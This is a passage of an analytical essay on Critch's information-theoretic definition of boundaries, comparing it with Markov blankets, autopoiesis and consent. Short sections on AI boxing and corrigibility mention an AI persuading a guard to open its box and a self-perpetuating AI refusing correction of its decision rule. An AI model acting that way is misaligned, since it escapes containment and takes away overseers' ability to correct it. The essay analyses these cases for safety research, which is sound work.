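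Mutual information depends on a probability distribution, here over possible histories of the world, so one must also choose that distribution. If the coin has two heads, the infiltration is zero even when the person's memory follows it perfectly, because there is nothing to learn. If the coin lands heads 99 times in 100, the infiltration is about 0.08 bits. An implant that pushes somebody's mood in the same direction every morning would likewise add nothing to the score if the distribution treats the push as certain. This is worrying in a safety measure, since a competent manipulator may be very consistent. To find out whether the implant matters, one would have to switch it off and see what happened, and mutual information calculated from observed frequencies doesn't include that experiment.

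The score can also be zero when an arrow is present. Suppose the coin lies on a table for an hour while the lamp shows which side is up, and somebody shouts the same result through the wall. The shouting reaches the person but adds nothing to what the lamp already shows, so it contributes no infiltration.

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) explains why measures of this type behave oddly. Conditioning on a variable removes the information that it duplicates, but adds information that exists only in combination with it. As an example of the second effect, suppose the person keeps a card on the desk and turns it over whenever the coin lands heads. If the card was equally likely to start either way up, you can't predict which side will be showing from the toss alone or from the starting side alone, but you can from both together, so infiltration is one bit. James and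 colleagues object to calling this a flow of one bit from the coin, because the information belongs to the coin and the card jointly. They accept that the coin has an influence, and a boundary is meant to control influence, so Critch's number is probably right in this case even if "information flow" is a loose name for it.

The first three clauses don't require the system to be alive, and the sealed flask meets them better than a cell does. A reader of Critch's essay pointed out that one can write the same two formulas for an ordinary textbook agent, with its internal state in place of V, its observations in place of P and its actions in place of A. One can also get perfect scores trivially by counting the whole world as boundary, because V and E are then empty and have nothing to leak. Clauses (a) to (c) define only an information-flow partition, so any claim that the partition encloses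 an organism has to come from clause (d).

### A cure, a poison and a lie

The formulas contain no term for whether an influence is good or bad. If a fair coin decides whether a nurse injects a sleeping patient with a drug or salt water, the injection bypasses the patient's senses, and the state of the patient's body afterwards shows how the coin landed. This counts as one bit of infiltration whether the drug is a cure or a poison, and whether or not the patient signed a consent form the day before.

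The number of bits is also a poor measure of importance. Background radiation constantly strikes molecules inside the body, and because V covers every detail, recording where the strikes land could take far more than one bit. Most of them make no difference to anyone's life. An AI that tried to keep total infiltration low might therefore work harder at shielding people from radiation than at keeping poison out of their veins. Giving more weight to the parts of V that matter could fix this, but the weights would have to come from outside information theory.

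A lie has the opposite problem, because it arrives through the proper channel. If a prankster rewires the lamp to light up for tails, the person will remember every toss wrongly. But the memory depends only on the lamp, so once you know the lamp's state, the coin adds no information about the memory, and infiltration is zero. It is also zero for a forged letter or a spoken lie, and it would be zero for a speech so persuasive that nobody could resist it.

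Critch does want to rule out some of this. *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, December 2022) applies the idea to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. A corrigible AI must leave people free to decide whether to correct it, so it must not interfere with their perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that reduces their autonomy. Feeding someone false perceptions would break that rule without producing any infiltration, so the rule must depend on something besides the two formulas, most likely clause (d), which concerns whether the system's decision-making survives.

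Lakin's summary of the definition, *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, makes that reply harder to give, because it equates boundary violations with infiltration across a human being's Markov blanket. It contrasts viruses, which get in whether we like it or not, with light, which activates the eyes so that they pass information to the brain. The comparison has some basis, since people do try to keep out viruses and let in light. But a commenter objected that it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can hijack you only through your normal inputs. If the environment is superintelligent, the commenter added, the only responsible course may be to take in no information for a very long time.

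That may be too pessimistic about human judgement, since people resist many bad arguments. But the commenter is right about what the guarantee covers. If all influence must pass through the senses, a person has a chance to inspect it, and how much this protects them depends on how well they can do that.

### Is a blush an action?

Garrabrant called Part 3a his favourite thing he had read in a year on LessWrong, the forum where it appeared. Critch had compared the new formalism with Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which represent the world as a combination of an agent's options and its environment's. Garrabrant had thought of a boundary as symmetrical, so that swapping inside and outside made no difference, and said the essay showed him how important that mistake was. He still thought Critch had divided the boundary wrongly.

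Critch's model puts each feature of the boundary into either the active part (A) or the perceptive part (P). Garrabrant proposed making the active part the smallest one that contains all the information flowing out of the viscera, and the perceptive part the smallest one that contains all the information flowing in from the environment. Together the two parts would cover the boundary, but they could overlap. He would also count the boundary as part of both the agent and the environment, whereas Critch treats it as a separate part of the world.

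Critch replied that A and P need only be the features that one side *primarily* controls. To decide which side that is, he suggested the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among people who produce something together. It averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could have joined. For example, a blush depends on how embarrassed someone is and on how hot the room is. Critch doesn't specify a unit of control, but if we use bits, embarrassment alone might account for 0.6 bits of the variation in the blush, heat alone for 0.2, and the two together for 1. Embarrassment adds 0.6 if we count it first and 0.8 if we count it second, so its share is 0.7. Heat adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its share is 0.3. Embarrassment has the larger share, so the blush belongs to the active boundary.

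Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an earlier draft and that a majority rule would sort every feature. He still doubted that the result would be a natural category, because both sides might control some parts of the boundary and neither side might control others. If a feature works like the card on the desk, where neither influence has a predictable effect without the other, the Shapley value gives each side half, so neither has a majority.

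The choice of label affects the leak counts. If we put the blush in A, the room's warming effect counts as infiltration, since no arrow should run from the environment to an action. If we put it in P, the visible embarrassment counts as exfiltration, since no arrow should run from the viscera to a perception. A small shift in the balance of control could therefore turn infiltration into exfiltration, even if the face behaves the same way. Overlapping parts would describe a blush better, but Critch would need new formulas, because the present ones would count a feature in both parts as a leak in both directions.

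Garrabrant also disliked building the model on physical variables and a single line of time. He didn't claim to have a replacement ready, and said that by "wrong" he meant only that he wished the model were slightly different.

### Friston's diagram without Friston's principle

*Knowing one's place*, which comes from Friston's school, divides the world into internal, external, sensory and active states. Internal states don't influence sensory ones, and external states don't influence active ones. These missing arrows are essentially Critch's clause (c), with "viscera" for internal states and "environment" for external ones.

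Critch started from scratch with Pearl's causal diagrams because he found it hard to tell from Friston's writing what counts as a decision, an inference or an action. After finishing a second draft, he came across a textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston with a picture on page 44 nearly identical to his own, which encouraged him. He disagrees with them about what happens inside the boundary.

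Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018), in *Answering Schrödinger's question*, set out the principle that Critch rejects. They start from the fact that an organism spends nearly all its time in a small set of the states it could possibly be in. A human body is usually at about 37°C, for example, and almost never at 20°C. The surprise of a sensory state is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a state that occurs half the time has a surprise of one bit and a state that occurs once in 1,024 times has ten. An organism that stays alive must keep its average surprise low. It can't calculate surprise directly, but it can work with a quantity called variational free energy:

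free energy = surprise + mismatch between the organism's beliefs and the best beliefs given its sensory data

The mismatch is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. An organism can reduce free energy by improving its beliefs or by acting to bring about sensations it expects. Ramstead and colleagues hold that all living systems persist by doing this.

Critch thinks it is a crucial mistake to assume that a living system minimises anything of this sort, and gives three reasons. Many organisms are better described as satisficers, which stop when a result is good enough, than as optimisers. Organisms can bargain collectively to save energy and use it for other goals, which may be arbitrary. Critch also expects that real organisms exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, which is different from avoiding surprise.

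The argument about bargaining is the weakest of these because it appears to treat free energy as something like fuel. For Ramstead and colleagues, variational free energy is a quantity from information theory, although they do connect it to thermodynamics. The argument about survival is more directly relevant to AI safety. An AI that tried to help people by keeping them unsurprised might make their lives monotonous. Friston's defenders could answer that people expect some novelty, so monotony would surprise them. But the AI would then need an accurate account of what people expect, which is close to the list of human values that boundaries were meant to replace. Critch's two formulas avoid this problem because they don't assume that the system has a goal.

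Some alignment researchers still find the other reading useful. The post *understanding agency through markov blankets*, from the MATS research training programme, treats agents as predictors that minimise surprise and uses this to explain goals and cognitive biases.

Critch calls his concept an "approximate directed (dynamic) Markov blanket". Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, remarked that, as far as he understood it, the concept isn't a Markov blanket, because Critch wants approximate information boundaries and a Markov blanket requires exact independence. He thought Critch perhaps shouldn't have used the term. Demski's objection is correct by definition, though the approximation may seem harmless in practice. The word "dynamic" changes the concept more than "approximate" does.

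Friston's blanket condition requires the inside and outside at any single moment to be independent, given the boundary at that moment. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) compare this with equations that describe how each part changes over time and leave out the same direct influences as Critch's diagram. They report that in general neither condition implies the other. For example, if somebody outside the room tosses the coin again at every step, the person's memory holds the previous toss, which is unrelated to the present one. Friston's condition therefore holds perfectly, even though 0.53 bits come through the wall at every step.

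Memory produces the reverse case. If the person saw the lamp an hour ago, and the lamp is now off but the coin is still on the table, the person's memory matches the coin although nothing in the present boundary accounts for the match. This violates Friston's condition, which Rosas and colleagues consider a serious limitation of the condition because it rules out old memories that aren't currently affecting behaviour. Critch's infiltration is zero in this case, since the coin adds nothing to a forecast of what the person will remember next. The dynamic version is clearly better for anything with a brain.

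Critch doesn't always stick to this definition. Part 3b considers the twin prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two identical reasoners must each decide whether to cooperate and are bound to choose alike. Critch says that no Markov blanket makes one twin fully independent of an environment that contains the other. That is true of the single-moment condition. But if both twins run the same program from the same starting state, one twin's present state is enough to predict what she will do next, and her sister's state adds no information. Infiltration and exfiltration are then both zero, so each twin has a perfect boundary by the formulas in Part 3a.

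Part 3a describes zero infiltration and exfiltration as a perfect information boundary, but both can also be zero when the inside and outside are changing in step. Transitions in Critch's model can be random, so a single random event could alter the next inside (V′) and the next outside (E′) together without anything in the present state predicting it. Rosas and colleagues show that a system of this kind needs a third check, on whether V′ and E′ are still related once you know the entire present state. Critch's diagram implies that they aren't, because it has no arrows between variables at the same moment, but neither infiltration nor exfiltration tests this.

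The same difference matters to researchers who want to use existing software. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), methods for finding Markov blankets usually look for approximate ones in the stationary distribution, the long-run pattern of how often each state occurs. A blanket that approximately holds in that distribution may still have a lot of infiltration.

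### Bits or preferences

In Part 3b, Critch recommends that researchers "define boundaries in terms of information flow, not preferences". The advice comes from a discussion of AI boxing, which means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few restricted channels. Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and avoids writing that humans "prefer" an AI to respect some boundary. He thinks some people had this backwards when they suggested that a properly aligned AI wouldn't need a box because it would stay where it was out of regard for our preferences.

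The advice is sound for a box. People build boxes in case an AI turns out not to care what they want, so a box that works only if the AI cares would be useless. Under the removal test, a box with no leaks still contains the AI after every agreement and shared value is taken away. Self-production is irrelevant too, since engineers build the box. The definition has the same weakness here as it did with lies. If V is the AI and A is its text output, an AI that talks a guard into opening the door has an exfiltration of zero up to that point, because everything it did went through the approved channel.

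Critch's more general reason is that different observers can agree on boundaries by counting bits, whereas they can observe preferences only indirectly, through behaviour. This is also why he hopes strangers would converge on respecting boundaries. A commenter replied that preferences are part of the world too and can be entirely visible, for example in a program's source code, but granted that human preferences seldom are. Hidden preferences are probably inside a boundary, and the boundary is then easier to detect than the preferences.

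That seems right for a skin or a locked door, which anybody can see, but less convincing for the quantities in Critch's formulas. To calculate a person's infiltration, an observer needs to know V, the state of the person's inside, and would have to infer it from behaviour, as with preferences, or look into the brain, which is a form of exfiltration. The observer would also need an enormous amount of data. Even if V, A and P consisted of only thirty yes-or-no variables altogether, they would have about a billion possible combinations, and a direct count would need repeated observations of each one that occurs. Observers would also have to agree on the division into parts, the length of a step and the probability distribution. Simplifying assumptions could reduce the work, but people can disagree about those too.

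A partition based on information flow describes what happens, but respecting a boundary depends on what should happen. Part 3b gives the example of an electrician who comes to repair the wiring in your home. The electrician may affect the house through the repairs you agreed to, but may not sneak in to unplug a heater, even to prevent an electrical fault, or use your thermostat to send emails from your account. Critch draws these relationships with the same kind of arrows as before. He calls them "very approximate supposed-to's" and says this is why Part 3a defined boundaries as approximate.

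But a boundary that leaks a little is approximate in a different way from one whose rules are broken. If the electrician jokes about the television series you are discussing on the phone, some information crosses outside the agreed job and nobody minds. If the electrician copies your key and comes in every night, there is a great deal of infiltration, so by Critch's measure the house has a worse boundary than before. An AI told to respect whatever boundaries it could measure would then protect this house less than its neighbours, because someone had already broken in. To avoid that, the AI would have to compare the present leaks with those that would occur if everyone kept to the agreement, and it can't learn the terms of the agreement by measuring information flow.

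## Critch's self-perpetuation clause: how close it comes to self-production

Clauses (a) to (c) don't distinguish an organism from a sealed flask, so Critch's definition relies on clause (d) for that. Clause (d) requires the boundary and the viscera together to carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four defining properties, including clause (d) itself. In other words, the system acts to keep itself going. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* justifies the clause partly on the grounds that systems that decide to perpetuate themselves tend to last longer, so we should expect to find more of them. Critch also wants humanity to keep perpetuating itself, and wants AI to respect that and perhaps help.

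### A rule that keeps itself true

Critch counts any function of this form as a decision rule:

r: (V, A, P) → probabilities for (V′, A′)

The rule uses the present viscera, actions and perceptions to assign probabilities to the next viscera and actions, ignoring the environment, E. Since the true probabilities may depend on E, the rule will usually be somewhat wrong, and Critch calls the size of this error its description error. One measure he suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise, in bits, of someone who forecasts with the rule instead of the true probabilities. A low error doesn't mean that the system decides well, because a rule may predict even bad decisions with no error.

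Take the room with the broken lamp, where a person overhears coin tosses through the wall and remembers them correctly nine times in ten. A rule that can't see the coin does best by giving heads and tails even odds. Its error is 0.53 bits per step, exactly the infiltration, because all it lacks is what the environment would have added. A rule that always gives heads a 90% chance has an error of about 1.27 bits, and the additional 0.74 comes from choosing a bad rule. On this measure, then:

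average description error = infiltration + shortfall of r from the best possible rule

Critch calls a rule a good fit for a period if its combined error over that time is small. From a good fit, he infers that the boundary can't have leaked much and that the system's own states and actions can't have done much to make the rule false. He describes the second result as making "sufficiently self-preserving choices". For example, a rule that has a cell patch its torn membrane can fit well, because the patched cell goes on following the rule, whereas a rule that has a cell digest its own membrane soon stops applying because the cell no longer exists. Following the rule has to lead to states in which the same rule still holds. Critch compares this requirement to a fixed point, which in mathematics is something that a procedure returns unchanged.

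The environment has a matching "situation rule":

s: (A, P, E) → probabilities for (P′, E′)

The situation rule forecasts the next perceptions and environment without using the viscera as input, so it can be perfect only if exfiltration is zero. If such a rule keeps fitting, Critch calls the environment sufficiently hospitable, and he suggests this as a definition of a niche. Survival requires both the situation rule and the decision rule. A trout's decision rule might cover swimming and breathing, and its situation rule might cover a stream that keeps flowing. But Critch doesn't make anyone responsible for keeping the stream flowing, and an AI could divert the water without ever touching the trout.

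Clause (d) depends heavily on the choice of decision rule, although Critch says the particular choice isn't crucial. V describes the inside in full detail, so one permissible rule can fit what a body does both when it is alive and when it is dead. If nothing leaks, that rule has no error before or after death, and clause (d) adds nothing to the demand that infiltration stay low. Dead bodies do leak when their membranes break down, but this takes a while, and a bacterium can starve inside an intact wall. To make death count as a failure, someone has to allow only rules that stop fitting when the system dies, which requires already knowing what its death consists in.

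### What has to persist

In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer requires an autopoietic system to keep regenerating its network of processes and to build and maintain its own boundary. On this account, the system dies when the network stops producing itself, even if what happens next is predictable. Clause (d) requires that a description of the system stay true, which can happen even if the system produces nothing.

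Clause (d) also doesn't specify who makes the boundary. A householder who calls a builder whenever the fence falls down makes decisions that keep a boundary in place, but the builder makes the fence. Critch does use the biological term "autopoietic", but loosely. In discussing road repairs, he applies it to both the people on a highway and their cars, although Maturana and Varela use the car as an example of a machine that isn't autopoietic.

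The parts of Critch's boundary also don't need to be replaced. Under clause (d), a shell that never wore out would be at least as good as one under constant repair, and probably better, since fewer decisions could go wrong. For Maturana and Varela, by contrast, continuous regeneration makes a system autopoietic. In the early simulation of a catalyst inside a chain, the chain keeps falling apart, so the system would soon have no wall if it stopped making new links.

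Metabolism is a less clear difference between the two ideas. *Cognition from life* argues that a living system is far from equilibrium and therefore needs a continual supply of energy, without which it dies and eventually becomes indistinguishable from its surroundings. Clause (d) doesn't mention energy, but the original theory of autopoiesis isn't very explicit about it either. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, agree with earlier critics that the theory is too abstract and doesn't develop the role of thermodynamics or the instability of living systems enough.

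### When a glider dies

Beer studies self-production in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. Four on squares in a two-by-two block stay on, because each has three neighbours that are on. Five on squares in a certain arrangement form a glider, which changes shape at each step and returns to its original shape after four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Beer counts a surrounding layer of off squares as the glider's boundary.

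In a discussion of both patterns in The Observer (1993), an electronic forum on autopoiesis, Conor Doherty thought that the glider was autopoietic "informatically" but that the block was "more like a rock", since it had no equivalent of metabolism. Clause (d) doesn't distinguish them this way, because the rule "every square stays as it is" describes an undisturbed block perfectly and indefinitely.

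Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul set out the glider's full production network in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024). A process is a small event in which neighbouring squares turn a square on, turn it off or keep it as it was. The network has 352 processes and 5,912 links, where a link means that the product of one process helps bring about another. Thirty-two processes lie outside the self-producing loop because they only yield "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves. The researchers used the network to work out which surroundings a glider can survive. They considered every arrangement of 78 squares covering the glider, its immediate surroundings and the next layer out. Among the arrangements with a glider in the middle, only about one in 786 still has it after the next step.

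Nobody had to choose a danger level to get that figure. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, call such limits intrinsic because they come from the network that regenerates the individual. Most computer models of cells use extrinsic limits, where the modeller declares the cell dead when, for example, its oxygen falls below a threshold or a hole in its membrane gets too big. Clause (d) works like an extrinsic limit, since whoever picks the decision rule determines what counts as the end of the system.

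Self-production still leaves the observer some choice. Beer and colleagues count a glider as gone if anything disrupts its organisation, however slightly. They note that one could instead count it as surviving if it re-formed immediately, and that this would move the line between life and death. This choice is much narrower than Critch's, because the glider's network already determines what has to re-form. A glider is also vastly simpler than a cell, and McShaffrey and colleagues doubt that any short list of a cell's processes will always predict whether the cell survives.

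### A bacterium, a server, a patient and a rock

A rock passes clause (d) as Critch wrote it. We can treat its interior as the viscera, the warmth that sunlight gives its surface as a perception, and the heat it gives off after dark as an action. The rule "stay solid, warm up by day and cool down at night" will then fit for thousands of years, because a good fit requires only that the rock do nothing to make the rule stop fitting. The rock also undermines the argument that self-perpetuating decisions explain why things last, since it makes no decisions and can outlast any bacterium.

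Critch avoids the word "agent" because many living systems aren't very agent-like, so he can't require deliberation. A small fix would be to choose a rule that describes the system in working order, and to require that the rule would have stopped fitting if the system had acted differently. A rock fails this test because it would still be a rock if it gave off a little less heat at night.

| | Can some rule keep fitting? | Would it stop fitting if the system acted otherwise? | Does the system produce itself? |
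|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server that restarts itself and renews its firewall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patient on life support | Yes | Depends on what counts as acting | Yes, with help |
| Rock | Yes | No | No |

The bacterium passes every test, but as it dies it may stop passing them at different times. The antibiotic ampicillin blocks the proteins that build its cell wall. Self-production starts to fail when construction stops, but a rule about swimming and feeding might still fit until the cell bursts. Spores are harder to judge because they can lie dormant with almost no metabolism, so a living spore and a dead one may both follow the rule "stay as you are". They would behave differently if food arrived, but they get the same score when the average covers only histories in which it never does.

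The server fits clause (d) well, and its decision rule is easier to find than the bacterium's because someone wrote it down. When the firewall crashes, a monitoring program starts a fresh copy, and the firewall keeps intruders from deleting the monitor. If the monitor did nothing, the arrangement would soon fail. This is self-maintenance, and a candle flame would pass the same test because it must keep vaporising wax to stay lit.

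The server doesn't seem to produce itself, even under the definition that Kliska and Nehaniv report, which requires a system to produce only those components "whose internal production is necessary" to keep it operating. A generous reader could argue that a server may get its chips from a factory, just as people can't make vitamin C and get it from fruit. But people find and digest the fruit themselves, whereas a technician has to fit the chips. Randy Whitaker, the editor of The Observer, denied that even the Game of Life's patterns are autopoietic, because the computer keeps them going and a hardware fault would end them. Beer avoids this objection by treating the game's rules as the physics of the glider's world. This defence doesn't work for a server, because its power supply is a component that wears out.

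A machine does the breathing for an unconscious patient on a ventilator, but self-production continues because the patient's cells still make their own membranes and the skin still heals. The patient also passes the stricter version of clause (d) if "acting" includes heartbeats and immune responses, but fails it if "acting" means choosing. An AI that respected only systems capable of choosing would withdraw its protection when the patient most needed it.

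Someone can turn off a patient's ventilator without breaking the skin or causing any infiltration, because everything the body undergoes comes through the airway. Critch's situation rule does at least capture that the environment is no longer hospitable. But a duty to keep a ventilator running is a duty to help, which doesn't follow from a duty to keep out.

### Two paramecia exchange DNA

The moral side of the definition depends on distinguishing a violation from a crossing that the system allows. Critch's example is a pair of paramecia, single-celled pond organisms, called Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary to exchange DNA. If Alex does this in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open its boundary too, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

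Suppose instead that a technician injects the same DNA into Bailey with a fine needle, and the hole closes afterwards. Bailey ends up with the same genes and continues to make its own membrane. The only difference is that Bailey's rule didn't let the DNA in. The example works just as well with two servers that check each other's credentials before exchanging files, even though servers don't produce themselves. Under the removal test, then, the difference between a crossing and a violation depends entirely on permission and not on self-production.

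Self-production supports a different distinction. Beer's *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides everything that can happen to a glider into destructive and nondestructive disturbances. If we applied the same distinction to Bailey, the injection would count as nondestructive, but so would picking someone's pocket or taking a blood sample from a sleeping person. A standard based on survival would therefore permit many acts that people consider violations.

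Critch's test resembles consent but lacks the conditions that usually make consent valid. The Belmont Report, which he admires for its respect for autonomy, requires that research subjects receive adequate information, understand it and agree voluntarily. A paramecium understands nothing, and its decision rule is a forecast of what it will do, so anyone who can trigger the rule has acted in accordance with it. If a parasite imitates the chemical signal of a willing partner and Bailey opens up, the parasite has followed Bailey's rule. A mugger whose victim hands over a wallet at knifepoint also passes the test, provided the victim's rule includes handing it over under threat.

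Clause (d) does catch some deception, because the rule must stay valid. If a false signal lures Bailey into a digestive chamber, Bailey stops making decisions, and a rule that describes a working paramecium soon no longer fits. But a fraud that takes a small sum from someone's account every month can leave their decision-making intact for decades. The clause therefore protects the decision-maker's existence much better than the quality of its decisions.

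Persuasion is a further difficulty because it can change how someone decides. A flexible rule can include the change, such as "after six months of these speeches, join the movement". The convert is then still following the same rule, so even brainwashing isn't a violation. Under a rigid rule that fixes how the person decides today, brainwashing would be a violation, but so would a good education. Critch could separate the two by requiring accurate information and freedom from pressure, but these are the familiar conditions for consent, and they can't be derived from how well a rule predicts behaviour.

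Critch calls letting someone else change your preferences a boundary opening, and considers it a serious vulnerability. He would like norms for it comparable to Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs from evidence. He doesn't think people should shut the boundary, because they get along partly by adopting the preferences of those around them. He hopes that the way embryo cells open channels to one another will suggest when people should let others influence them. He doesn't have these norms yet, so the paramecium test can't use them.

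### An AI that opens its boundary

Critch uses the same idea of opening to explain corrigibility. A corrigible AI has to let people cross its boundary to shut it down, stop an action before it happens or rewrite its code. An incorrigible AI defends that boundary too well, and a solution to the problem would specify how and when the AI should open it. Critch compares this to telling a defensive person to "open up". The AI must also respect people's own boundaries by not interfering with their thinking about whether to correct it.

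Accepting correction fits awkwardly with clause (d). A system that satisfies the clause acts so that its decision rule stays true of it, while a correction may be an attempt to end that rule. The conflict shrinks if the rule itself allows correction, for instance "do the assigned work, and accept any change from an authorised engineer". Even a shutdown can follow the rule if the rule says that the machine stays off until someone restarts it. But a system that perpetuates its rule still has a reason to refuse one correction, which is replacing the whole rule, including the part about accepting changes. A fully corrigible AI must accept that correction too, so it can't be committed to perpetuating its rule as clause (d) describes.

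The paramecium test creates a second problem. Alex may enter only because Bailey's rule allows it. If people may enter an AI only when its rule allows it, they depend on that rule working properly, but people usually need to correct an AI because something in it has gone wrong. A box that holds only an AI that wants to stay inside has the same weakness. Engineers would be safer with a switch that works whatever the AI decides. An AI that lets people in willingly is still useful, because it won't look for ways to disable the switch.

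Most people want the opposite arrangement for human beings. A surgeon who could operate on patients regardless of their decision would be a threat. Clause (d) can't explain why a person's permission should be necessary but not an AI's, because a person and a self-maintaining AI can both satisfy it. Whoever writes the AI's instructions has to decide whose refusal counts, and in Critch's account of corrigibility people have already decided in their own favour.

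## Agents that move: whether a partition can be found without already knowing the agent

To respect people's boundaries, an AI first has to find the people. In the examples so far, someone had already decided which variables belonged to whom, and the person in the room with the lamp sat still. Most people move around, and where they go depends partly on what they see and hear. In November 2023 Abram Demski published an argument that this kind of movement rules out Markov blankets as a way of marking an agent's boundary. He credited it to Sam Eisenstat, who also studies the theory of agents. Demski later retracted part of the argument, but it is still unclear how much one has to know about an agent before drawing a partition around it.

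### A step to the left or right

A model of a strip of three cells has a separate variable for what each cell contains at each moment. An agent in the middle cell watches a lamp that is equally likely to turn red or green, then steps left on red and right on green. To draw a blanket around the agent after the step, we have to say which cells are the agent. The answer must be the same for both colours, because a blanket is a set of variables in the whole model, which covers both outcomes.

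| Cells we count as the agent | Lamp turns red | Lamp turns green |
|---|---|---|
| Left only | Agent | Air, and we miss the agent |
| Right only | Air, and we miss the agent | Agent |
| Left and right | Agent and a cell of air | Agent and a cell of air |

None of these sets contains the agent and nothing else in both cases. Adding the middle cell wouldn't help, since the agent has just left it. If the lamp always turned red, the left cell would contain exactly the agent. A blanket can also enclose an agent that sits still or moves at a predictable speed. The problem grows with every choice the agent makes. On a longer strip, with a new signal before each step, the agent could be in any of eleven cells after ten steps, so any set certain to contain it also contains ten cells of air.

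The extra air also makes the leak counts wrong. Suppose we count both side cells as inside the agent. Half the time, a leaf lies just beyond the empty cell and the wind blows it in. By Critch's measure, that is one bit of infiltration, although nothing has touched the agent.

Demski calls it a mathematical error to choose the boundary after seeing where the agent moves. A set of variables is a Markov blanket if, once we know their values, we can learn nothing more about one side from the other. If we already know how everything turned out, there is nothing left to learn, so any set of variables passes this test.

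Demski allowed one solution, which is to build a model with a variable for the agent's state at each moment, wherever the agent is. But a modeller who can do that has already found the agent and doesn't need a blanket to identify it.

### Skin temperature, wherever the skin is

John Wentworth, who has written a lot about Markov blankets, thought the argument defeated only a narrow version of the idea. In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, he accepted it for blankets made of nodes in a given network, but argued that the definition requires only conditional independence and that anything calculable from the state of the world can serve as a variable. He admitted that tracking a moving thing was tricky and that he had no full answer ready.

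Demski illustrated the proposal with the temperature and lighting of the agent's skin. On the strip, skin temperature is the temperature of whichever cell the agent occupies, left or right. This number stays with the agent whatever the lamp does.

Wentworth then objected to his own proposal, because if we knew which calculation gave us the blanket, we would presumably already know where the agent was. Demski disagreed, arguing that we can know that skin temperature and similar quantities form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He seems to be right, because we can write down the formula for skin temperature before the lamp comes on. But the formula includes the condition "if the agent is there", so whoever writes it needs a way to tell an agent from a cell of air, even if they don't need to know where the agent is.

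Demski added a note to his post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. He reported that Eisenstat was also somewhat satisfied with Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions.

Critch's definition already allows calculated variables. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the viscera, actions, perceptions and environment are all functions of the state of the world, so they can follow an agent along the strip. Let V be the agent's memory, P the colour its eye registers, A the movement of its legs, and E everything else, including which cell the agent is in. The legs change the agent's position, so A influences E, and the position affects what the eye sees next, so E influences P. Critch's diagram permits both influences, so counting the agent's location as part of its environment causes no leaks.

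A commenter on Lakin's summary made a similar suggestion about a grasshopper, an example Demski had used earlier. A good predictive model would describe the grasshopper by its age, hunger, and distance from light and shade, and a jump would change some of these properties without changing its boundary. Another reader asked how an AI would find such properties in the first place, which neither Wentworth's reply nor Critch's definition explains.

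### Two ways to warm an agent

Demski guessed that calculated variables might lose their causal properties. Critch needs those properties because he distinguishes perceptions from actions by the direction of influence.

Suppose the left cell is at 10°C, the right cell is at 30°C, and the agent is in the left cell next to its food. We can raise its skin temperature to 30°C by heating the left cell or by moving the agent to the right cell, but the agent can still reach the food only if we heat the left cell. The effect of raising its skin temperature to 30°C therefore depends on how we do it, so we can't say what skin temperature itself causes.

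Another commenter proposed a repair based on causal abstraction, a way of checking whether a simple causal model is faithful to a detailed one. Call the detailed model D and the simple one S. One map, τ, translates each state of D into a state of S. A second map, ω, translates each intervention we might make in D into an intervention in S. For every intervention i, the two routes must agree:

τ(result of doing i in D) = result of doing ω(i) in S

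If chance is involved, both sides are probability distributions. A simple model that represents the agent's situation only by skin temperature fails this test, because heating and carrying both become "set skin temperature to 30°C" but have different consequences. Adding the agent's position solves the problem and makes the model's causal arrows usable again. Heating then becomes "set skin temperature to 30°C and leave position alone", and carrying becomes "set position to right", after which the skin warms up by itself.

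This test seems a good answer to the worry about causal direction, but it checks a simple model that someone has already proposed. A model with a single variable that never changes also passes, since every intervention translates into doing nothing. So the test can reject a bad description of an agent, but passing it doesn't show that the model contains an agent.

### Dividing objects or dividing possibilities

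Scott Garrabrant had drawn a more general distinction a year before Demski's post, in a follow-up to Critch's essay. He used "boundary" for a division of the world's objects into groups and "frame" for a division of its possible states into independent questions.

| First switch | Second switch | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Yes |
| Off | On | No |
| On | Off | No |
| On | On | Yes |

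We can separate the two switches as objects in only one way. But any two columns of the table identify the state completely, and any answer in one is compatible with any answer in the other. We can therefore describe the four states by the two switches, by the first switch and whether they match, or by the second switch and whether they match. Every division of objects gives a division of states, but the converse isn't true, because whether the switches match isn't located in either switch.

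Garrabrant's frames can also include a shared boundary. Suppose a third switch sits between the other two as a wall and counts as part of both the agent and the environment. Each side then has four possible states, but the wall has the same state on both sides in only eight of the sixteen pairs. Once the wall is fixed, the inside and outside switches can be on or off in any combination, which is what screening off means when we consider only what is possible, without probabilities.

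Garrabrant thinks we need frames for genes, memes and algorithms. A tune that a thousand people know can survive if one of them forgets it, so no fixed collection of atoms is the tune. A program that moves to a backup machine when the first one fails poses the same problem as the agent on the strip. Garrabrant expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones, which would make the problem more pressing.

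Critch faces the same problem when he discusses functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of every copy of its own algorithm. He describes such an agent as drawing its boundary around all the copies. But the agent still has to decide which nearly identical programs count as copies, so Critch says the theory moves the question of where to draw boundaries from physical space to a space of possible algorithms.

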